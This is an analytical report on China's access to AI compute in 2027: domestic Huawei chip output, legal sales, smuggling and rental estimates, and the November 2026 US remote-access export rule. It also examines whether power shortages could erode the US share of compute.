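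6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

He thinks the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs, because Meituan said they had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. The training would have taken about 33 days if the chips ran at 30 per cent of their rated speed, a level Huawei has reported on a smaller cluster. Meituan's account is technically plausible, but nobody outside the company has verified it. LongCat is also not as good as the leading models.

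Training a stronger model would take longer. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs would need about 49 days to train a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, while the same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. Developers also have to test designs and data beforehand, so the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute they need. A few Chinese companies could probably get enough domestic chips for such a project in 2027, but that would leave fewer for everyone else.

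### Huawei's software

CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips, affects how much of the chips' rated speed customers can use. It came out in 2018, more than a decade after Nvidia's CUDA. Developers have complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their programs to CANN. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its rated 16-bit speed is 76 per cent of the H100's.

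Huawei's software is likely to improve. The company has published much of CANN's code and connected it to popular AI programming tools. It also gave the Ascend 950 hardware support for the way CUDA programs organise their work, which should make Nvidia software easier to adapt. Epoch AI expects more Chinese developers to help Huawei find and fix problems, as DeepSeek already does, because they have few other chips to use.

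Better software would get more work out of chips China already has, so it could help sooner than new factories. But it would have a limited effect on the gap with the United States. If Huawei's CANN software improved enough in 2027 for every Ascend chip to do 50 per cent more work, Huawei's output of 0.7 to 1.5 million H100e would be equivalent to roughly 1 to 2.3 million at today's efficiency, or between 2 and 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

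### DeepSeek's planned site at Ulanqab

The data centre DeepSeek plans to build in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, would be one of the largest known users of Huawei's chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, which Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources.

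The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly wants would provide 81,000 H100e. Nvidia makes that much compute in about 31 hours. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's existing Horinger data centre contains the same amount. For DeepSeek, it would be a large increase. In a leaked transcript that Cunningham examined, its founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, a tenth as many.

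Filling the order could take more than a year, according to Mint. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* notes that the chips would use only part of the site's planned power. If the new chips drew as much power per H100e as Horinger's older chips, a full gigawatt would support more than 900,000 of them, almost three times Huawei's expected 2026 output of 950DTs.

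DeepSeek plans to use the Ulanqab chips only to run its models, although Huawei designed the 950DT for training too. DeepSeek has also reportedly been developing its own chip with SMIC for running models. If that succeeds, DeepSeek may need fewer Ascends, but its chip would use capacity at the same Chinese factories.

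## How much foreign compute China can still obtain

China's own factories will probably make one to two million H100e in 2027. Chinese companies also obtain foreign compute by buying chips legally, smuggling them in, or renting chips in other countries. In one week of November 2026, the US government restricted renting and Nvidia stopped its legal sales to China. China's foreign supply in 2027 depends largely on whether those two decisions last.

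### Legal sales

Until April 2025, China could legally buy the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but the H20 does so little arithmetic that this came to only about 220,000 H100e. They paid roughly $80,000 per H100e, when an H100 cost about $25,000. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but Beijing then restricted imports.

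On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A month later, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) promised case-by-case review of licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) sets several conditions:

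- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the shipments of that chip to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not divert factory capacity from chips for American customers.
- An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.

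The 50 per cent cap could seriously limit H200 sales to China. Nvidia must ship 1.2 million H200s to American customers, who are now moving to newer chips, before it can sell China 600,000. McGuire's scenario of three million H200s for China in one year would have required six million for the United States, more than all the AI chips he estimated Nvidia would make in 2025.

Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026 Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had not delivered an H200 to any of them. Nvidia then recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in its third quarter, about 2 per cent of its revenue. At $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, or fewer if the H200 costs more than the H100.

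On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that Nvidia's China business faced growing scrutiny after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned.

About 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. They would give China 600,000 H100e, about two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026. They would help even more with running models, because in Morgan Stanley's comparison an H200 produces almost three times as many tokens per second as the best Chinese chip. At that rate, 600,000 H200s could do the work of about 1.7 million of those Chinese chips.

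The reported figure of 600,000 H200s may be too high. At $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter. Unless Nvidia sold many of them just before that quarter, either most were still unsold or there are fewer than reported.

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so any chips that arrived in Hong Kong under licence have already passed the American controls. Whether they reach Chinese data centres may now depend more on Beijing than on Washington. Beijing needs them less than it did a year ago. TrendForce projects that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump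 summit* (2026).

### Smuggling

Smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. That would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's compute would be smuggled.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It began with indictments and press investigations that described chips going missing or leaving their legal supply chains. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the compute:

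| Case | Allegation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, an American server maker | Employees diverted servers worth $2.5 billion | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | About 50,000 of the chips it imported are missing from its data centres | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | Various | about 30,000 |

Neither of the large cases is proven. US prosecutors say that Supermicro servers worth $510 million reached China, and they also claim that most of the servers ordered through an intermediary went there. The Megaspeed figure comes from Bloomberg, which reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

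Megaspeed's data centres are in Malaysia, and the server shipments missing from Malaysia's export figures somewhat support the suspicion that servers are sent on from there. But customs records do not identify the chips inside a server, so they cannot show how many advanced chips took this route.

To estimate total smuggled compute from the known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. Its median guess is about 25 per cent, partly because investigators detect similar shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a total of 530,000 H100e, which implies that the known cases delivered about 130,000, less than half the amount alleged. The total would be about 1.3 million if only 10 per cent of smuggling became known, and less than 170,000 if 80 per cent did.

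Epoch AI's other method looks at dealers inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Some dealers sold dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order for 2,000. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking the geometric midpoint of each range gives a rough idea of the result:

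75 dealers × 1,600 chips ≈ 120,000 chips a year

Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which would raise the total to nearly 150,000. Its full model also allows for a few very large dealers, and its median estimate is 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined.

Averaging the two methods produces a narrower range than either gives alone. This may make the estimate look more certain than it is, because both methods depend on press reports and probably count some of the same chips.

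The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and ChinaTalk made earlier estimates, which are lower but well within Epoch AI's range:

| Smuggled compute, in H100e | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | | 159,000 |
| 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's figures are higher largely because it assumes smugglers moved better chips. It counts more H100s and fewer older A100s in 2024, and more Blackwells in 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method of counting dealers. CNAS's estimate is also very uncertain, with a range of 13,000 to 599,000 H100e.

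According to Epoch AI, chip smuggling into China tripled between 2024 and 2025, reaching about 4 per cent of the compute the world added in 2025. The ban on the H20 probably contributed. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of chips in China between April and July 2025, while the ban was in force. Since then, American investigations have disrupted several of the largest operations, which may reduce smuggling.

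However, each smuggled chip now provides more compute. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.3 H100e. If smugglers moved about 280,000 chips in 2027, as they did in 2025, and all were B200s, the yearly total would rise from 480,000 to about 640,000 H100e.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies such as ByteDance rent advanced chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, partly because US rules make it difficult for them to own such chips abroad. Since late 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this includes foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had earlier advised that its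 rules did not cover computing services such as chip rental, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

Rented chips have helped Chinese developers train some of their best models. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at a US think tank, cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Hindustan Times). Kimi K3 is among the strongest open models, so the quality of Chinese models is weak evidence of how capable Chinese chips are.

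ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100e abroad. The estimate is uncertain, but if it is right, they rent more compute than Huawei will make in 2026. The amount is probably growing quickly, since the Malaysian and Indonesian sites added 0.7 million H100e between January and October. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled compute through 2025.

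### The US rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict these rentals with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that the seller knows will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power.

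BIS sets the limit at 12 million points of total processing performance, the same measure Dean used in his forecast. An H100 has about 15,832 points:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, or four of its newer GB300 racks, would also exceed the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Either is a small number for a large data centre. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that earlier in November, Nvidia had told operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that condition could leave 49,000 for Chinese customers, while the new rule leaves 757 unless the operator has a licence.

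Operators cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting their chips among several buildings, because BIS counts data centres that share work over a network as one. Even if BIS treated every site separately, Chinese companies would need almost 1,600 sites to rent 1.2 million H100e without a licence, and none would be large enough to train a leading model.

Sellers must also obtain the data centre's checks on its users, including whether anyone in China owns or controls those users. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes the seller knows the chips are for a restricted use. The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers companies that use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese customers.

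These are the main dates:

- 19 November 2026: the rule took effect.
- 19 December 2026: shipments that were already on their way must be complete to qualify under the old rules.
- 19 January 2027: public comments close.
- 17 February 2027: data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit need a licence to continue.

The same rule includes the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt from this requirement but must still follow the limit on serving Chinese customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some preapproved companies. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, which is how Huawei obtained its dies from TSMC.

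The biggest gap in the rule may be that it does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in American data centres, because those chips have never left the country. If Chinese developers moved their work from Malaysia to Texas, the chips they used there would count towards the American-hosted share even though China was using them.

BIS can also approve any number of rentals, because it will review applications case by case rather than presume refusal. Recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see online, are exempt. This could help ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. However, The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes systems with generative models. A company could claim the exemption and then use the chips for something else, which BIS might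 find hard to detect.

Fedasiuk thinks the rule's success will depend on enforcement, and warns that Chinese companies may use countries outside the five the rule names. The worldwide limit would still apply there, but BIS would have fewer chances to inspect shipments beforehand. The US government says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia will also require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, which should make large rentals harder to hide.

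A court might overturn the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new powers to regulate remote access. BIS now claims that it has had some of those powers since 2023 and that certain past rentals were already illegal. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. Until a court decides, though, they give operators a reason to drop Chinese customers, since keeping them could add to the operators' legal risk.

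### Whether Washington or Beijing will change course

The Trump administration is divided over chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China. But the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a harder line on China than Lutnick. Fedasiuk believes the scandal around Huang made officials more willing to act, so support for the rule could weaken as the scandal gets less attention.

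On 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try. If he carried this out, the share of compute hosted in the United States would rise, and Chinese companies would have fewer foreign data centres to rent from.

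Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised to cooperate more on AI but announced no breakthrough on chips. Earlier that week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute.

China's most obvious way to retaliate is to restrict mineral exports. It had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November, and the wider trade truce ends in January. Blocking these exports could put pressure on Washington to relax the rule, but it would not in itself give China more chips. At the September summit, the US trade representative said his side had refused to negotiate over export controls that protect national security.

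### Low and high cases for 2027

The table estimates how much each channel could add to the compute available to China in 2027. A negative number means China would lose compute it can use now.

| Channel | Low case, H100e | High case, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 0 | 0.6 million |
| New legal sales | 0 | 0.7 million |
| Smuggling | 0.2 million | 1.3 million |
| Renting abroad | −0.9 million | 2.3 million |
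| Total | −0.7 million | 4.9 million |

The low case assumes that Nvidia does not resume sales, Beijing keeps the Hong Kong chips out, and smuggling falls to the bottom of Epoch AI's range for 2025. It also assumes that three-quarters of existing rentals end, which is a guess because nobody yet knows how many licences BIS will grant.

In the high case, Beijing releases all the Hong Kong chips and the United States reverses its policy. Chinese companies spend $18 billion on H200s at $25,000 each, the same amount they spent on H20s. Together with the Hong Kong chips, this comes to 1.3 million H200s, which the cap would allow only if American customers had received 2.6 million. Smugglers move twice as many chips as in 2025, all B200s. New rentals start at about 0.9 million H100e a year, based on this year's growth in Malaysia and Indonesia, and increase 2.5-fold, in line with worldwide compute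 additions.

All of this is unlikely to happen at once. Companies that can buy chips legally have less reason to smuggle or rent them, so more of one kind of supply would probably mean less of another.

Chinese factories should add another one to two million H100e. The compute that China can use would therefore grow by about 0.3 million H100e in the low case and 6.9 million in the high case. If the world adds 75 million H100e in 2027, China's share would fall whether or not rentals are counted. Even the high figure is only 9 per cent of the new compute, less than the 12 or 13 per cent of existing compute that China may be able to use now. Without rentals, the compute located in China would grow by between 1.2 and 4.6 million H100e, which is at most 6 per cent of the world's additions, compared with about 10 per cent of the current stock.

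To keep its share, China would probably need access to Blackwell chips, which the Trump administration has so far refused to allow. Bernstein expects Chinese companies to spend $69 billion on AI chips in 2027. The Supermicro case implies a price of about $18,000 per H100e for a mix of chips, about half of them Blackwells. At that price, $69 billion would buy 3.9 million H100e. If these purchases replaced the new H200 sales in the high case, China would gain about 10 million H100e in total, or 13 per cent of the world's additions. This estimate is generous because it assumes Chinese companies spend their whole chip budget abroad, yet still counts two million H100e from Chinese factories.

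China would then roughly keep its present share but add less than a third of the 33 million H100e it needs to match American additions. The remaining 23 million would cost another $400 billion at the same price.

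## Whether electricity will limit the United States before 2028

China could increase its share of AI compute without adding any chips if American companies ran out of electricity for theirs. The disputed claim is that, before the end of 2027, a lack of power will leave idle or send abroad enough American chips to change national shares. Higher electricity bills, local protests and late projects do not by themselves make the claim true.

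Idle chips would affect the shares much less than chips sent abroad. Epoch AI counts chips on delivery, so a chip in an American warehouse still counts towards the American share by location, while one sent abroad counts towards another country's. The table below assumes, as before, that the United States holds 74 per cent of 48 million H100e at the end of 2026 and is due to receive 58.5 million (78 per cent) of the 75 million added in 2027.

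| Share of new US chips without power | US share of working compute if they stand idle | US share by location if they go abroad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 25% | 73% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% | 53% |
| 75% | 63% | 41% |
| All | 55% | 29% |

Even if American companies switched on none of next year's chips, the United States would still have more than half of the world's working compute. It would stop hosting most of the world's working compute only if it sent about 56 per cent of those chips abroad and other countries had enough power to run them. Few of the chips could legally go to China.

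### How much power the new chips need

A data centre's IT power is the electricity its computing hardware can draw, and its facility power also includes cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, so each watt of IT power requires about 1.3 watts of facility power on average.

Dividing a site's IT power by its compute gives the power needed for each H100e. These are recent figures for American sites, mostly from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*:

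| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100e | Kilowatts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | Google | 210 MW | 293,000 | 0.72 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| Meta Aiken | Nvidia | 129 MW | 147,000 | 0.88 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |

Next year's chips should need less. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 per cent a year, which would bring the figure for Nvidia's chips down from about 0.85 kilowatts to 0.6. The most efficient sites planned for 2027 need only 0.4. For 58.5 million H100e, the totals are:

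| Kilowatts per H100e | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23 GW | 30 GW |
| 0.6 | 35 GW | 46 GW |
| 0.85 | 50 GW | 65 GW |

The middle row is the most reasonable estimate, but not all of that power has to be ready by December 2027, because chips take time to install. Epoch AI assumes four months between sale and operation for Huawei's chips. If American companies take as long and deliveries grow 2.5-fold a year, about 43 million H100e would be due to start operating in the United States during 2027, and they would need about 34 gigawatts.

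AI in the United States now looks likely to need about 94 gigawatts by the end of 2027, almost twice the 50 that Dean expected when he argued that the country could easily find the power. American AI had about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025, if the country's share of AI power matched its share of compute. The chips delivered in 2026 need about 26 more, and 2027 would add another 46. The total is between 6 and 7 per cent of American generating capacity, using Dean's estimate of that capacity.

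### Whether data centres are opening fast enough

No public source lists every American data centre that will open in 2027, but Epoch AI's tracking shows how quickly the large ones are growing. Between 19 October and 5 November 2026, five American sites added 592 megawatts of IT power:

- Stargate Abilene: 206 megawatts
- Lake Mariner: 168
- New Carlisle: 127
- Meta Aiken: 60
- Meta Los Lunas: 31

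At that pace, the tracked sites would add 12 gigawatts of IT power in a year, or 16 gigawatts of facility power. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the database's coverage at 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. If untracked sites grew at the same rate, all sites together would add about 35 gigawatts of facility power a year, close to what the United States needs in 2027.

However, eighteen days is a short sample, and Epoch AI has to estimate many opening dates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The calculation suggests that American companies are building at roughly the right speed, but it cannot rule out a shortage of 10 or even 20 gigawatts.

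The largest sites will provide only part of the new capacity. Of the five biggest planned campuses, only Colossus 2 is due for completion in 2027. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, Amazon's at New Carlisle, the Stargate site in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion are due in 2028, though parts of them may open earlier. American companies will therefore depend on dozens of smaller projects, which are harder to track.

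Some of the best-known projects have come close to their schedules. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026 when it introduced its data-centre tracking, and Colossus 2 now has 1.475 million. Abilene's planned capacity was due by summer 2026 but arrived a few months late. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*), and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around 1 November.

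Both are prominent projects with wealthy backers, so they may be finishing faster than typical sites. Still, they show that companies can build at this scale in the time available. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, and that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The United States needs slower growth than this, adding about 1.8 times as much power for chips delivered in 2027 as for those delivered in 2026.

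### Generating power on site

Companies can avoid waiting for a grid connection by installing their own generators. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. It also installed batteries. Workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the site grew quickly:

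| Date | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (planned) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

SpaceXAI had learned from its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, where the local utilities initially approved only 150 megawatts and planned to add 150 more later. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* says power slowed the project more than chips, cooling or networking did. Mobile generators helped the company open the site anyway. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the site started up four months after the first generators arrived.

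Other companies may find this hard to copy. SpaceXAI rented many of its turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. When SemiAnalysis examined the deal, Solaris had a fleet of about 600 megawatts and orders for 1,700, of which SpaceXAI accounted for 67 per cent. All those orders together would meet only 5 per cent of the 34 gigawatts needed in 2027. But other companies are building their own power plants. Kern mentions a Chevron plant in Texas that will supply a Microsoft data centre without using the grid.

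Batteries can power a data centre during short periods when the grid is under strain. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data centre that agrees to draw less power from the grid during those hours can often connect without waiting for new power plants. Even if it shut down completely for 100 hours a year, it would lose only about 1 per cent of its computing time.

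Texas already requires some of this flexibility. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, sets rules for cutting power to new customers that use 75 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Data centres also rarely use all the power they reserve. Epoch AI estimates that they use 60 to 80 per cent of capacity on average, because some chips are idle or need maintenance. Grid operators still have to plan for peak demand, but data centres with generators or batteries can lower it.

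### The evidence for a shortage

Some researchers think power is already the main limit on the growth of American compute. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* starts from that premise, but Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

Several grids are short of capacity. The magazine Works in Progress reports that PJM, which runs the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of Texas, forecasts a power shortage in summer 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecast ends before then, but a grid operator that expects a shortage in 2028 may refuse new customers in 2027.

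Utilities are more likely to refuse or delay new connections than to suffer widespread blackouts. Gramlich, an energy expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), said that utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot serve reliably. Data centres may instead wait years for full service or accept connections that utilities can interrupt. Another interviewee, Burke, predicted that 50 to 60 per cent of data-centre projects would be delayed.

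If delays kept 55 per cent of the necessary capacity from opening in 2027, the United States would be about 19 gigawatts short, enough to power 24 million H100e. If that many chips sat idle, it would have about 71 per cent of the world's working compute. If they all went abroad instead, about 57 per cent of the world's compute would be in the United States. The country would keep a majority in either case, though the delays would be a serious setback for American companies.

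Burke's estimate probably does not translate directly into missing chips. Developers announce more projects than they can complete, and a company can move its chips to another site if one is late. A three-month delay may also have no effect on the year-end total.

Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be short about 49 gigawatts of power by 2028, according to Heffernan's opinion piece on a markets website, *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. That is more power than all the chips delivered to the United States in 2027 would need. The figure presumably covers several years of planned data centres, some of which would never have received chips.

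### The pause in Texas

The number of projects waiting for a grid connection is a poor guide to future demand. ERCOT's queue reached 474 gigawatts in 2026, more than five times its grid's record demand. Data centres account for about 90 per cent of the queue, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). At 0.78 kilowatts of facility power per H100e, those data centres could run about 550 million H100e, more than ten times the compute the world will have at the end of this year.

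Thomas Gleeson, Texas's chief utility regulator, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Developers sometimes request connections at several sites for one project, and Senate Bill 6 now requires them to disclose duplicates within Texas. The requests still cause delays. According to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close*, ERCOT received 225 requests in 2025 but had designed its process for a queue of 40 to 50 projects. By the time it finished studying one project, new requests had often made the results out of date.

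On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres trying to connect to the grid and stopped new approvals until the audit was complete. ERCOT suspended a joint study of large projects, for which developers had submitted proposals totalling about 205 gigawatts, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). Regulators later let ERCOT keep processing applications during the audit. But Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that no large data centre would win approval until after the November elections.

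In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed its normal reviews on 16 November, and its first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. By then, Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt approvals until the legislature passes new laws. She takes office on 19 January.

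ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to regulators on 17 December. By early December, 95 per cent of the projects had responded, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to make their individual answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The public will therefore probably see a total for the queue but not which projects are real.

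The pause on new connections matters more for 2028 than for 2027, because most sites that will open in 2027 are already under construction. Abilene's final buildings appear to have opened while the pause was in force. A long moratorium could still stop projects that are under construction but lack a final connection or permit. Companies might respond by installing more of their own generators.

Texas has 15 of the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state. If Texas were due to host a quarter of the new American capacity in 2027, but none of it opened and all the chips went abroad, the American share by location would be about 65 per cent. If the chips went to other American states, which seems more likely, the share would hardly change. Restrictions would have to spread to many states at once to threaten the American majority.

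### Horinger and Colossus 2

China's position is almost the reverse, with plenty of electricity but too few chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) uses satellite images to compare the Huawei site with Colossus 2.

The researchers measured the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much power their computers could use. They estimated that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they checked this against a 304-megawatt electrical substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers helped show which buildings were operating.

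They then estimated how many chips Huawei could have installed, based on its sales and assuming a four-month delay before chips begin operating. The three buildings in operation contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total. The 90 per cent confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

| Date | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger's compute as a share of Colossus 2's |
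|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 81,000 H100e on 170 MW | 1,112,000 H100e on 946 MW | 7% |
| Latest estimate | 81,000 H100e on 170 MW | 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW | 5.5% |
| February 2028 (planned) | 141,000 H100e on 351 MW | 1,824,000 H100e on 1,531 MW | 8% |

The dates in the first row are close enough for a fair comparison. Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts in June, and Horinger's third building was operating by 18 August. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, so the often-quoted 7 per cent is out of date. The last row assumes that Colossus 2 does not grow after February 2027.

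Horinger uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while Colossus 2 uses about 0.85. A site like Horinger would therefore provide only 40 per cent as much compute as Colossus 2 from the same amount of power. With Colossus 2's chips, Horinger could run about 200,000 H100e on its present power supply.

Huawei's newer chips may not use less power per H100e. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to use Ascend 950DTs and add about 37,000 H100e on 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. One likely reason is that the 950DT uses power to move data quickly to and from memory, and that speed doesn't count toward its H100e figure.

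Another Huawei site, at Wuhu in eastern China, has an estimated 53,000 H100e on 197 megawatts, or 3.7 kilowatts per H100e. The figure is probably this high in part because many of the site's chips are H20s, which Nvidia weakened.

### Why China's spare power does not create compute

China builds far more generating capacity than the United States. Heffernan reports that China added more than eight times as much in 2025. A commenter on the blog Apricitas Economics puts China's wind additions alone at about 119 gigawatts, roughly ten times the American figure. Neither source is ideal, but both figures fit BloombergNEF's forecast that China will add more than 3.4 terawatts by 2030, or nearly 700 gigawatts a year if averaged over five years.

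These figures are the most that new plants can produce at one time, and wind and solar plants usually produce much less. If China's new wind farms averaged a quarter of their maximum output, their 119 gigawatts of capacity would supply about 30 gigawatts.

That is still much more than China's new chips will need. Chinese factories are expected to produce one to two million H100e in 2027. At 2.1 to 3.6 kilowatts each, with the same allowance for cooling as in the United States, these would require about 3 to 9 gigawatts. One year's new wind farms could supply several times that.

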